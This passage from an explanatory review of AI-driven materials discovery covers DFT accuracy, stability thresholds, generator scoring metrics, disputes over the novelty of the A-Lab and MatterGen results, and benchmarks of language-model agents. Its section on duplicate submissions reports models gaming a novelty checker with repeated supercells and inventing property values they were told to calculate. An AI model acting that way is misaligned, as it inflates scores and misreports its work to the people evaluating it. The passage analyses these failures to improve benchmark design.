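DFT is often much worse at predicting band gaps than energies. *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development* (2026) compares calculated and measured band gaps for 24 solids. The average error was 1.66 eV for PBE, 1.26 eV for r²SCAN and 0.66 eV for HSE06, a slower functional. PBE's errors were all underestimates. For gallium phosphide, a semiconductor used in light-emitting diodes, PBE gave 1.60 eV instead of the measured 2.35 eV, so a screen that relied on PBE and required a gap of at least 2 eV would wrongly reject the material.

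Some models are designed to generate candidates with a desired property from the start. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes one, Microsoft's MatterGen, which refines a random arrangement of atoms step by step into a crystal. Further training on labelled examples can make it more likely to generate crystals with, for example, a high magnetic density or a chosen band gap. Researchers still use DFT to check whether the candidates have the property, so the same errors remain.

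### How far DFT is from experiment

Bartel and colleagues compared formation energies calculated with two DFT functionals, PBE and SCAN (the predecessor of r²SCAN), with measured values for 1,012 compounds. *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with PBE and r²SCAN. The figures below are average absolute differences from experiment, in eV per atom.

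| Quantity | Cases | PBE | SCAN or r²SCAN | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy | 1,012 | 0.196 | 0.088 (SCAN) | Bartel and colleagues |
| Formation energy | 1,234 | 0.164 | 0.087 (r²SCAN) | Huang and colleagues |
| Decomposition energy, with at least one compound among the products | 646 | 0.070 | 0.059 (SCAN) | Bartel and colleagues |
| Decomposition energy, with only compounds among the products | 231 | about 0.035 | about 0.035 (SCAN) | Bartel and colleagues |

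Much of PBE's error of 0.196 comes from its treatment of pure elements, especially gases such as oxygen. An error that large would make a pass mark of 0.1 almost meaningless. But when a compound competes only with other compounds, the energies of the elements cancel out and the error falls to 0.035, close to the 0.030 by which two collections of experimental measurements differ. For these compounds, DFT predicts stability more accurately than the errors in its formation energies suggest.

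The simulator still makes mistakes near the hull. Huang and colleagues found that uncorrected PBE energies put Fe₂O₃, the iron oxide in rust, 0.017 eV per atom above the hull, and manganese oxide (MnO) 0.039 eV per atom above it. Both are on the hull with r²SCAN. A screen that used uncorrected PBE and accepted only materials exactly on the hull would reject both oxides.

Whether r²SCAN or PBE is more accurate depends on the kind of material. *Testing the r2SCAN density functional for the thermodynamic stability of solids* (2022) reports that for compounds containing transition metals, the average error in formation energy was 0.097 eV per atom with r²SCAN and 0.137 with PBE. For intermetallics, which are compounds made of metals, PBE was more accurate, with an average error of 0.070 eV per atom compared with 0.086 for r²SCAN.

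One precaution is to repeat the calculation with a second functional, although the two can share an error. Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of GNoME's discoveries with r²SCAN, and 84% of those with two or three elements stayed stable, as did 86.8% of the four-element compounds they tested. The comparable figure for materials already in the Materials Project was 90%, so GNoME's search did not rely much more on quirks of PBE than earlier work did.

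**Temperature.** The standard hull uses energies at absolute zero. At a real temperature $T$ and pressure $P$, the stable phase is the one with the lowest Gibbs free energy,

$$G = U + PV - TS,$$

where $U$ is the internal energy, $V$ the volume and $S$ the entropy, which is higher when the atoms have more ways to arrange themselves and vibrate. As *Thermodynamics-Informed Machine Learning for Energy Materials Discovery* (2026) explains, a phase with an unfavourable energy at absolute zero can become stable when heated if its entropy is high enough.

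The correction for heat and vibration is usually small at room temperature. Bartel and colleagues put its effect on formation energies at about 0.007 eV per atom. At furnace temperatures, it can determine whether a material is predicted to be stable. At 1,200 kelvin, an entropy advantage of half of Boltzmann's constant per atom lowers a material's free energy relative to competing phases by about 0.052 eV per atom. That would move the original A₃B from 0.05 eV per atom above the hull to just below it. *Rapid estimation of synthesizability windows of inorganic materials from first principles* (2026) describes how fast learned models have begun to make free-energy calculations practical for large numbers of compounds.

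**Kinetics.** The hull shows which phases have the lowest energy but not how quickly atoms reach them. Diamond has a slightly higher energy than graphite, yet it lasts indefinitely at room temperature. Engineers want one form of hafnium oxide for computer memory because a voltage can reverse its electric polarisation. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) puts this form about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable one and uses a threshold of 0.1 eV per atom to avoid excluding it. Conversely, a material on the hull may never form, because another phase grows faster or no suitable starting materials exist.

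### Faster substitutes for DFT

Because DFT is slow, large screens use surrogate models for most calculations. The surrogate is usually a *machine-learned interatomic potential*, a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them from their elements and positions. Developers train it on DFT results.

A good potential can come very close to DFT in accuracy. *Technical Note on Matlantis PFP v9* (2026) compares the predictions of a potential trained on r²SCAN data with measured formation energies. For crystals made of elements that earlier versions already covered, the potential's average error was 0.081 eV per atom and r²SCAN's was 0.080. For crystals with newly added elements, the errors were 0.093 and 0.084. Most of the potential's error therefore seems to come from DFT, so imitating DFT perfectly would hardly reduce it.

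Potentials are less reliable on unfamiliar structures. Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative design of inorganic materials* that developers train them mostly on crystals whose atoms are close to their resting positions, so they may do badly on metastable or disordered structures. New candidates are more likely than known materials to be either.

A less obvious error is to compare a potential's energies with a hull calculated by DFT, which is tempting because the DFT hull already exists. If a potential overestimates the energy of every phase, including the pure elements, by 0.06 eV per atom, it gives A₃B an energy of −0.39. Against the DFT hull at −0.5, the candidate appears to be 0.11 above and fails the 0.1 threshold. But the potential also puts AB at −0.94 and pure A at 0.06, so its own hull at A₃B is −0.44. The candidate is 0.05 above that hull, the same distance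 as in DFT.

Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for *LeMat-GenBench*, a benchmark for models that generate crystals. They treated DFT results as correct and measured each potential's F1 score, which combines the share of its "stable" predictions that were right with the share of stable crystals it identified. A perfect score is 1. With a threshold of 0.01 eV per atom, the potential Orb-v3 scored 0.66 against the DFT hull and 0.81 against a hull built from its own energies. The score for another potential, UMA, rose from 0.67 to 0.83. Neither reached 1 because real errors vary from one material to another and cancel only in part. The improvement is still large, and it requires only new energies for the competing phases, not a better model.

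Some researchers correct DFT energies instead of replacing DFT. Huang and colleagues trained a network to convert PBE energies into r²SCAN ones, with an average error of 0.014 eV per atom. In six test systems, PBE and r²SCAN gave different results for the stability of eight phases, and the network matched r²SCAN for six of them. But it also put the molybdenum chloride MoCl₄ on the hull, while r²SCAN places it 0.116 eV per atom above it.

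### Scoring models that generate crystals

A generator can produce stable crystals simply by copying known ones. The *S.U.N. score* therefore counts only structures that are stable, unique and novel. Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, write the score of a structure $x$ as

$$\text{SUN}(x) = S(x) \cdot U(x) \cdot N(x).$$

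Each factor is either 1 or 0. $S$ is 1 if the energy above the hull is within a chosen threshold, $U$ is 1 if the structure does not repeat another one in the batch, and $N$ is 1 if it does not match a structure in a reference collection. A generator's score is the average over everything it produces.

Zeni and colleagues used this score for MatterGen in 2025. They relaxed 1,024 of its structures with DFT, and 78% fell within 0.1 eV per atom of the Materials Project hull, compared with 75% for a larger hull built from 850,384 structures. Only 13% lay below the first hull and 3% below the second. The share counted as stable therefore ranges from 3% to 78%, depending on the cutoff and the hull. They also found that 61% of the generated structures were new and that MatterGen was more than twice as likely as earlier models to produce S.U.N. structures.

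*Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025), a separate DFT evaluation, found that 17.8% of MatterGen's structures were within 0.1 eV per atom of the Materials Project hull. This does not refute the 78% figure, because the two evaluations differed in more than the sample of crystals, but the two figures give very different impressions of the model.

Betala and colleagues changed one condition at a time. Their main reference hull comes from LeMat-Bulk, a collection of about 5 million structures. The alternative hull comes from MP-20, a much smaller selection from the Materials Project.

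| Change in the test | Generator | Share counted as stable |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold lowered from 0.1 to 0 eV per atom | MatterGen | 36.5% → 0.5% |
| Hull built from LeMat-Bulk instead of MP-20 | PLaID++ | 27.2% → 6.4% |
| Structures relaxed before scoring | ADiT | 0.1% → 17.6% |

With the strictest threshold, the larger hull and no extra relaxation, none of the 12 generators reached a S.U.N. score of 1%. The best, PLaID++, produced 22 qualifying structures out of 2,500. But this threshold is of little use for judging new crystals, because almost all real ones fail it too. When Betala and colleagues ran the same test on crystals that the Materials Project marks as experimentally made, only 2.2% counted as stable. One likely reason is that the benchmark averages the results of three potentials. A known crystal generally cannot lie below a hull that already includes it, so its average is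 zero only if all three potentials put it on the hull. The looser category, which accepts up to 0.1, separates the generators better. MatterGen led in that category, with 15.8% of its structures metastable, unique and novel.

Recatala-Gomez and colleagues put the share of generated structures that are both stable and novel at 5% to 35%. The choice of threshold, hull and relaxation can change the result so much that a figure in this range means little unless the paper reporting it also states those choices.

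Justifications for the 0.1 eV per atom threshold include the energies of crystals that chemists have already made, the accuracy of DFT and the likely effect of entropy. But the threshold rejects many real materials. Negishi and colleagues found that about 20% of the experimentally made crystals in the Materials Project lie more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, and 4.9% lie at least 0.43 eV per atom above it. If the goal is to find materials that someone can make, these crystals are false negatives. Some may form only under high pressure or survive because they decompose slowly, and the DFT energies of others may be wrong.

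Negishi and colleagues propose replacing the pass or fail with a gradual score. A crystal on the hull gets 1, and the score falls in a straight line to 0 at $\tau = 0.4289$ eV per atom:

$$cS = 1 - \frac{E_f - E_{\text{hull}}}{\tau}.$$

Negishi and colleagues also make uniqueness and novelty gradual, so a near copy of a known crystal scores lower than a very different one. On the new stability scale, A₃B drops from 0.88 to 0.48 after the discovery of A₂B, instead of going from a pass to a fail. A gradual score suits ranking because a small error in energy changes it only slightly. The higher limit also gives credit to more crystals that nobody will be able to make, and they warn against reading the score as a probability of synthesis.

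## Are the materials that pass simulation new, and can they be made?

Laboratories have made many of the materials that pass simulation, but several of the best-known "new" ones were slight variations on known compounds. Researchers mistake such variations for new materials mostly because simulations usually treat crystals as perfectly ordered.

### A robotic laboratory tries 58 targets

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders with robots. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 58 target compounds. DFT calculations placed each compound on the convex hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it. For 52 of them, the team knew of no earlier report of synthesis.

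1. A model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, based on similar known materials. A second model chose the temperature.
2. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and ground up the product.
3. An instrument recorded the product's X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks whose angles and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. Learned models worked out which compounds could have produced the peaks. An automated *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one, then estimated the amount of each.
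4. If the target made up no more than half of the product, an algorithm used the results to propose another recipe.

Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab made 41 of its 58 targets (71%) in 17 days. It tried 355 recipes, and only 130 of them (37%) produced their target.

The check in the third step tests whether the target could explain the diffraction pattern, but it gives much less evidence about whether the target is new.

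### Why a known compound can look new

One of the targets was Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. In the predicted structure, the two metals occupy separate sites in a fixed pattern. But in the mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for many years, the metals share the same sites. At this composition, each metal site has a three-in-four chance of holding magnesium and a one-in-four chance of holding nickel. This is *atomic disorder*, also called chemical or compositional disorder. The crystal has a regular framework, but which element occupies each site is partly random.

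In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) found some form of disorder in 47% of the 219,719 entries they examined in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimentally determined structures. In 34% of all entries examined, different elements, usually chemically similar ones, shared a site.

Crystallographers can record such a site as "75% magnesium, 25% nickel", but a DFT calculation needs a definite atom in every position. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (Peng and Zhong, 2026) explains that experiments measure an average over many arrangements, while a simulation usually computes one. Averaging over all of them quickly becomes impractical, since even a small block of Mg₃NiO₄ with 32 metal sites has about 10.5 million ways to place its eight nickel atoms, though many are equivalent by symmetry. Large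 databases therefore tend to contain one or a few ordered versions of a disordered material.

The standard calculation also leaves out entropy, which favours disorder at higher temperatures. For a completely random mixture, the entropy per shared site is

$$\Delta S = -k \sum_i x_i \ln x_i,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $x_i$ is the fraction of the sites that element $i$ occupies. For three parts magnesium to one part nickel, this comes to $0.56k$. At 1,000°C it lowers the free energy by about 0.062 eV per metal atom, or 0.031 eV per atom once the oxygen is included. In this simple model, the ordered form is stable at that temperature only if its energy is lower than the random mixture's by more than 0.031 eV per atom. Cooling the sample may not restore the order, because the atoms can become too slow to sort themselves out.

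The ordered version can then look like a new material in a database search. The A-Lab team chose targets that the Materials Project marked as "theoretical", meaning they had no counterpart in the ICSD. But *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds. An ordered version of a well-known disordered compound can therefore carry the "theoretical" label. Some known compounds are also missing from the ICSD.

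Diffraction sometimes shows whether a laboratory has made a material with its metals ordered or mixed at random. Ordering the metals in Mg₃NiO₄ should add several peaks to the pattern, including one near 21.1 degrees, and the A-Lab's pattern lacks them. The edge of the unit cell is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's sample. If the edge changes in proportion to the composition, the sample is about 26% nickel oxide, close to the intended 25%. So the A-Lab seems to have made the right composition with the metals mixed at random.

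For other compounds, ordered and disordered structures are hard to distinguish with X-rays. The A-Lab reported five oxides of lead and antimony in which another metal replaces some of the antimony. In one, that metal is tin, which has 50 electrons to antimony's 51, so the two scatter X-rays almost equally, and the predicted ordered structure and the disordered one produce nearly identical patterns. Chemists described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s, and Leeman and colleagues note that the family is related to Naples yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians.

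### The A-Lab dispute and correction

Leeman and colleagues reviewed the A-Lab's results compound by compound, concentrating on 36 that the original paper classed as full successes. Two of these had needed human help. The 36 exclude seven other products that contained less than 50% of the target by weight. The reviewers found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
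|---|---|
| The fitted structure matches the diffraction pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the one that was predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound itself is already in the ICSD | 3 |

The model for KMn₃O₆, for example, fits poorly. It misses some of the strongest peaks, while K₀.₃MnO₂, a known compound with nearly the same composition, reproduces most of them. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

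They also argue that any claim to have made a new material has to rule out every known material that could plausibly have formed under the same conditions. If a mixture of known compounds explains the powder pattern equally well, there is no reason to infer an unknown one. A good fit alone doesn't show that a material is new, because different structures can produce the same pattern.

They reconstructed the data for their own analysis from published plots, which lost some quality, and they do not present their fits as definitive. Where X-rays cannot distinguish order from disorder, a lack of evidence for ordering doesn't prove that the metals are disordered. But the burden of proof is still on whoever claims the new compound, especially when the disordered version is known to form.

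Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted further data that he said confirmed the compounds. He also wrote, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but explained that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the robotics, but a weaker one of a paper with "novel materials" in its title, since readers wanted to know what the lab had made.

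In January 2026, *Nature* published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand. The new analysis, which reviewers assessed, confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. The team removed a 41st compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. If it no longer counts as a target, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%. The team also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and the corrected title says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

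The 36 compounds in the correction are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, and the two papers address different questions. The correction largely accepts the criticism about novelty but maintains that the A-Lab usually identified its products correctly. A sample can be correctly identified without being new, because the original paper sometimes fitted a disordered version of the target and still counted a success. If the re-analysis kept that rule, the 36 confirmed compounds could include one that had been known for decades.

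### MatterGen's test compound

The same difficulty arose with MatterGen, Microsoft's crystal generator. Its developers asked it for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals (GPa), and a laboratory in Shenzhen made one of its proposals, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆. Microsoft's *MatterGen*, a summary published alongside the research paper in January 2025, calls the product a novel material whose structure matches the prediction, "with the caveat of compositional disorder between Ta and Cr". Its measured bulk modulus was 169 GPa, about 15% below the target.

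Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the material was not new. The sample has the structure of rutile, a form of titanium dioxide, with tantalum and chromium sharing the metal sites. In 1971, chemists reported a rutile oxide with equal amounts of the two metals, and they published its structure in 1972. That compound is in the ICSD and in the reference data that the MatterGen team used to check for novelty. When one of the two published structures is rotated by 90 degrees, their atoms occupy the same positions to within the measurement error. The unit cells differ by 0.03% in one dimension and 0.6% in another.

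The remaining difference is in the proportions. MatterGen proposed one tantalum atom for every two of chromium, so tantalum should fill 33% of the metal sites. Juelsholt refitted the published diffraction data and obtained 43%, which is closer to the 50% in the known compound. He traces the discrepancy to the original fit, which set the atoms' vibrations to zero. That is physically impossible, and the fit can compensate for wrong vibrations by changing how much of each element it puts on a site. When Juelsholt fixed the vibrations at a small positive value, tantalum still filled about 41% of the sites. He acknowledges that his own figure could be wrong, because it depends on a correction for an instrument whose details he did not have, and he suggests measuring the sample again.

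Even with the intended proportions, Juelsholt would not count the material as new. Tantalum and chromium mix in a wide range of ratios while keeping the rutile structure, so anyone can name a ratio that nobody has made. He makes exceptions for a mixture of elements that nobody has considered before and for an exact ratio that gives an unusually good property. TaCr₂O₆ does not qualify under the second exception, because the known compound from the 1970s has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, which is closer to the desired 200 GPa than TaCr₂O₆ came.

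The MatterGen developers knew about the general problem and measured novelty with an algorithm they had written to test whether two ordered structures are versions of the same disordered one. It may have missed this match because the known compound has a different ratio of tantalum to chromium. Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, and they do not appear to have replied in public.

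Juelsholt is right on his main point, that the laboratory made a known type of mixture and that the ordered crystal MatterGen proposed has yet to be made. His title slightly overstates the case by saying that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", since the exact composition he criticises was not in that dataset. He also looked through the other compounds the team had released and could not identify any that chemists had already reported, apart from some iron-based oxides that Zeni and colleagues had themselves described as probably disordered.

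### What is new among GNoME's predictions

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of predictions as carefully as Juelsholt checked TaCr₂O₆. For GNoME, Merchant and colleagues instead reported that experimenters had independently made 736 of its stable structures. These matches show that the search can find real compounds and support the method's accuracy, but they don't add to the number of new materials, because someone had already made them. The 736 are about 0.2% of the 381,000 predictions, but this is not a success rate, because chemists have not tried to make most of the predicted materials and failed attempts rarely appear in databases.

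Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, judged GNoME's predictions as experimental chemists would. They proposed that an important prediction should be novel, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three.

Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random from the 384,870 in the public database and found a closely related known structure for every one. In Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, for example, hafnium and zirconium are so alike that they would almost certainly share sites, and niobium would probably join them. That would make the compound a variation on Zr₄Ir₂N, which is already in the ICSD. Ten entries are too few for a precise estimate. If a quarter of the database had unprecedented structures, a random sample of ten would still contain none of them about 6% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri also accept that a known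 structure type with different elements can be a new compound, but they consider many of these compounds obvious extensions of earlier work.

Their stronger evidence comes from the whole database. Ordering the atoms usually makes a crystal less symmetrical, so artificial ordering should make less symmetrical structures more common. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's database, which account for about 35% of entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of entries. Some real compounds also become less symmetrical at low temperature, but Cheetham and Seshadri found no sign of this in the entries they examined.

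One entry, TbSmF₃₀, seems implausible because it contains far more fluorine than its two metals could normally bind. Much of the fluorine is present as F₂ molecules inside the crystal, which no known fluoride contains. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that this result comes from DFT's difficulty with the energies of gases.

**Usefulness.** They counted 18,138 compounds of scarce radioactive elements such as actinium and promethium, and another 23,529 containing technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up 11% of the database. Some might interest nuclear chemists, but they are not practical materials for everyday products such as phone batteries.

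Cheetham and Seshadri still welcomed the method as promising. 404 Media reported their finding of no "strikingly novel compounds" in the sample alongside Google's announcement of "nearly 800 years' worth" of knowledge. I think the database still has some value despite the criticism, because a chemist can use a list of plausible compositions even when the predicted atomic ordering is wrong.

Software can flag some of the doubtful cases. Jakob and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a compound's composition alone whether its elements will share sites. It was right for 90% of test compounds, compared with 65% for labelling every compound as ordered. The team also applied its classifiers to computed databases. According to the University of Bayreuth, the results suggested that most materials in one database could have properties markedly different from those predicted. *DMFlow* (2026)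 describes a model that instead generates disordered crystals directly, along with the first benchmark for such models.

### Why stable materials fail to form

A material can be new and stable and still be very hard to make. Among the A-Lab's 58 targets, Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between a compound's computed stability and whether the laboratory made it. Small differences in energy near the hull were therefore a poor guide to success. This doesn't show that stability is irrelevant, because all the targets were on or very near the hull.

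Slow reactions affected 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make. Powders often react in stages, and an intermediate compound can be so stable that little energy remains to drive the last step. One recipe for CaFe₂P₂O₉ first formed two phosphates, and the final step from these to the target released only 0.008 eV per atom. The A-Lab's algorithm found a route through a different intermediate, which left 0.077 eV per atom for the final step, and the yield rose by about 70%. The convex hull is the same for both routes, so it can't be used to choose between them.

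Other targets failed because an ingredient evaporated or because the sample melted and formed a glass. In a few cases the calculation was probably wrong. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists have made LaMnO₃ many times, yet DFT puts it 0.12 eV per atom above the hull. With a more accurate energy for LaMnO₃, the target would probably not have counted as stable.

The A-Lab's recipes worked more often when the target closely resembled a material in the published literature, so novelty and ease of synthesis are hard to achieve together. The sodium-lithium yttrium chlorides, an earlier success from the search for battery electrolytes, are a family in which the proportions of two similar metals can vary. Researchers who want a useful material may be satisfied with such a result, even if a crystallographer would not call it a new structure.

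Developers are also trying to make generators propose more practical materials. *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026) describes CrysVCD, a component that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology add to existing models so that fewer designs are unusable.

### Asking language models for a recipe

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, a company's own benchmark from 2026, asks language models for both a material and a way to make it. The goal is an electrical insulator that conducts heat well, which would help to cool chips stacked on top of one another. To count as a computational discovery, a material must be new and dynamically stable, and must meet four thresholds:

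- a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre per kelvin
- a dielectric constant below 10
- a Young's modulus, or stiffness when stretched, of at least 20 GPa
- a shear modulus, or stiffness when twisted, of at least 6 GPa

The seven models tested found more than 500 such materials in total. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged the most per run, at 4.0, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 3.4. Newer versions have since replaced all seven models.

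The recipes were much worse. Specialists in thin-film deposition wrote the marking criteria, a language model applied them, and the specialists reviewed and calibrated its marking. Of the recipes for more than 500 materials, a reviewer would attempt only one, which came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Discovered Materials gives a breakdown for four of the models.

| Model | Critically flawed; would not attempt | Could attempt, but unlikely to succeed | Plausible; would attempt |
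|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the rejected recipes had no reasonable way of forming the intended crystal, and some were dangerous. A specialist might write better recipes, so the rejections don't prove that the materials are impossible to make. The marking was also done by a model predicting what would happen in a laboratory, and that model may share some of the blind spots of the models it marks. Discovered Materials is trying to make the material whose recipe was judged plausible, which will provide one laboratory test.

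### One crystal, 58 submissions

The benchmark's novelty check had a simpler weakness. It compared only unit cells, but many different unit cells can describe the same crystal. Two copies of the smallest repeating block, placed side by side, form a larger block called a *supercell*, which repeats to produce the same material. On an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted one compound of hydrogen and carbon 58 times as ever larger supercells, and the checker accepted each as new. Claude Opus 5 submitted one material 10 times in a run in the same way.

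Claude Fable 5 also made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity, although it had been told to report only calculated values and warned that the grader would recompute them. Recomputing the values keeps invented numbers from affecting the score, but it cannot detect duplicates, because every copy has the required properties.

Reducing each structure to its smallest repeating block before comparing it would catch the supercells. Another of the model's strategies is harder to rule out. The model worked through a series of diamanes, diamond-like carbon films with hydrogen on their surfaces, adding a layer of carbon each time. This changed the formula from C₂H to C₃H, C₄H and C₅H, and the model wrote in its running commentary that "each distinct composition adds a ~0.74-scoring candidate". Any test that compares formulas would count these as different materials. Whether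 C₅H is a discovery depends on how different a material must be to count as new, which Juelsholt and the MatterGen team also disagree about.

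## Can an AI agent tell when its simulator is wrong?

Some AI agents can tell when their simulator is wrong, but most current models do not do so reliably. In a November 2026 benchmark on heat conduction, two of nine language models nearly always measured a material's properties correctly, even though their simulator left out some of the physics. The other seven often reported wrong values, along with ranges given as 95% certain to contain the true value.

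### Three ways a simulator can mislead

Simulators divide space and time into small steps, and steps that are too large give wrong answers even when the equations are right. In August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform, sank in a Norwegian fjord after a wall gave way under water pressure. According to SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, the design simulation approximated the wall inaccurately and underestimated the shear stresses in it by 47%. The engineering association NAFEMS sets a simplified version of the wall as an exercise in *NBC Number 06* (2016), in which engineers make the simulation's grid finer to improve the answer. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that the design rules also overestimated the wall's strength.

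A simulator can also leave out physics that matters. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth by treating it as a solid body that cools by conduction. The older such a body is, the more slowly its temperature rises with depth near the surface. From measurements of that rise, Kelvin obtained an age of 24 million to 400 million years, according to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007). The true figure is about 4.5 billion. The same calculation with modern values gives at most 96 million years, so better measurements would not have fixed the error. His former assistant John Perry found the mistake in 1894. The surface layers stay warm for far longer if heat moves more easily through the deep interior than through the crust, for example by convection.

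Finally, the data may be unable to determine the answer. Under Perry's assumptions, the measured temperatures fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Something similar can happen in a laboratory. Suppose someone heats the front of a very thick plate with constant power $q$ per unit area and records only the temperature there. After time $t$ it has risen by

$$\Delta T = \frac{2q}{\sqrt{k \, \rho c}}\sqrt{\frac{t}{\pi}},$$

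where $k$ is the conductivity and $\rho c$ is the heat capacity per unit volume. Only the product of the two appears, so a material with twice the conductivity and half the heat capacity would give exactly the same curve. In less extreme cases the data do constrain each parameter, but too weakly to be useful. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology* fitted biological models to ideal data with 100 times as many points as parameters, and many parameters remained very poorly determined.

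A finer grid corrects numerical errors but not missing physics. If the experiment contains no information about a parameter, neither a finer grid nor better physics will help estimate it.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Fitting a simulator means adjusting its parameters until its output matches the data. If the simulator lacks something, the parameters shift to make up for it. The statistician Tony O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, demonstrates this with an imaginary machine that turns effort $x$ into work $y$. The model is $y = \beta x$, and the machine's true efficiency $\beta$ is 0.65. But the real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is

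$$y = \frac{0.65x}{1 + 0.05x}.$$

O'Hagan fitted the straight line to noisy measurements from this machine. The table gives the estimated efficiency, with its standard deviation.

| Range of effort measured | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

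More data make the wrong estimate look more certain. In the middle row, the true value is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than six with 91. With unlimited data, the estimate is closest to the true value when the machine runs gently, because friction then has the least effect.

The difference between a simulator and reality is called *model discrepancy*. Statisticians often add a term for it:

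$$z = \eta(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $z$ is a measurement, $\eta$ is the simulator's output with parameters $\theta$, $\delta$ is the discrepancy and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Adding $\delta$ does not solve the problem, because for any $\theta$ there is some $\delta$ that makes the match perfect. When O'Hagan added a flexible $\delta$ to the machine's model, the range for the efficiency became much wider but still missed the true value of 0.65. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, recovered the true value only by adding realistic knowledge of the discrepancy, such as that the losses are zero at zero effort and then grow.

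A wrong model can also pass a test on new data. In *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) generated data from one published model of a human heart cell and fitted a slightly different model to them. The fitted model matched the cell's electrical pulses at one beat per second and, in a common validation test, predicted them very accurately at two beats per second. Yet none of its eight fitted values was close to the true one, and the stated uncertainties were tiny. Lei and colleagues then simulated a drug that blocks 75% of one of the cell's currents. The true response was a slightly longer pulse, but the fitted model predicted that the cell would fail to reset after a beat.

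In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) asked AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, to build models of physical devices. One of these device models fitted the data as closely as the noise allowed, but it created energy from nothing.

The errors left over after fitting a model often indicate whether it is adequate. If it is, they should look like random noise. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when they form a smooth pattern instead.

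### Measuring a plate with a flawed simulator

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a benchmark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tests whether agents notice such problems and can work around them. An agent receives a simulator of heat conduction and data from one experiment, in which a heater warmed the front of a plate while the back cooled in air. It can design up to four more experiments, choosing the heater's power, the duration and the positions of the thermometers. It must then report the plate's conductivity, its heat capacity and how readily its back loses heat, each with a 95% range, and predict the result of an experiment with three times the permitted power and duration.

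The agent does not know what, if anything, is wrong. The simulator's grid or time steps may be too coarse, or the first experiment may be uninformative. In other tasks the simulator omits one of four effects: conductivity that changes with temperature, a glued joint inside the plate, radiation from the front, or heat loss through the sides. Some tasks combine a coarse grid with missing physics, and some offer a choice of simulators. In about 30% of tasks nothing is wrong, which identifies agents that distrust everything.

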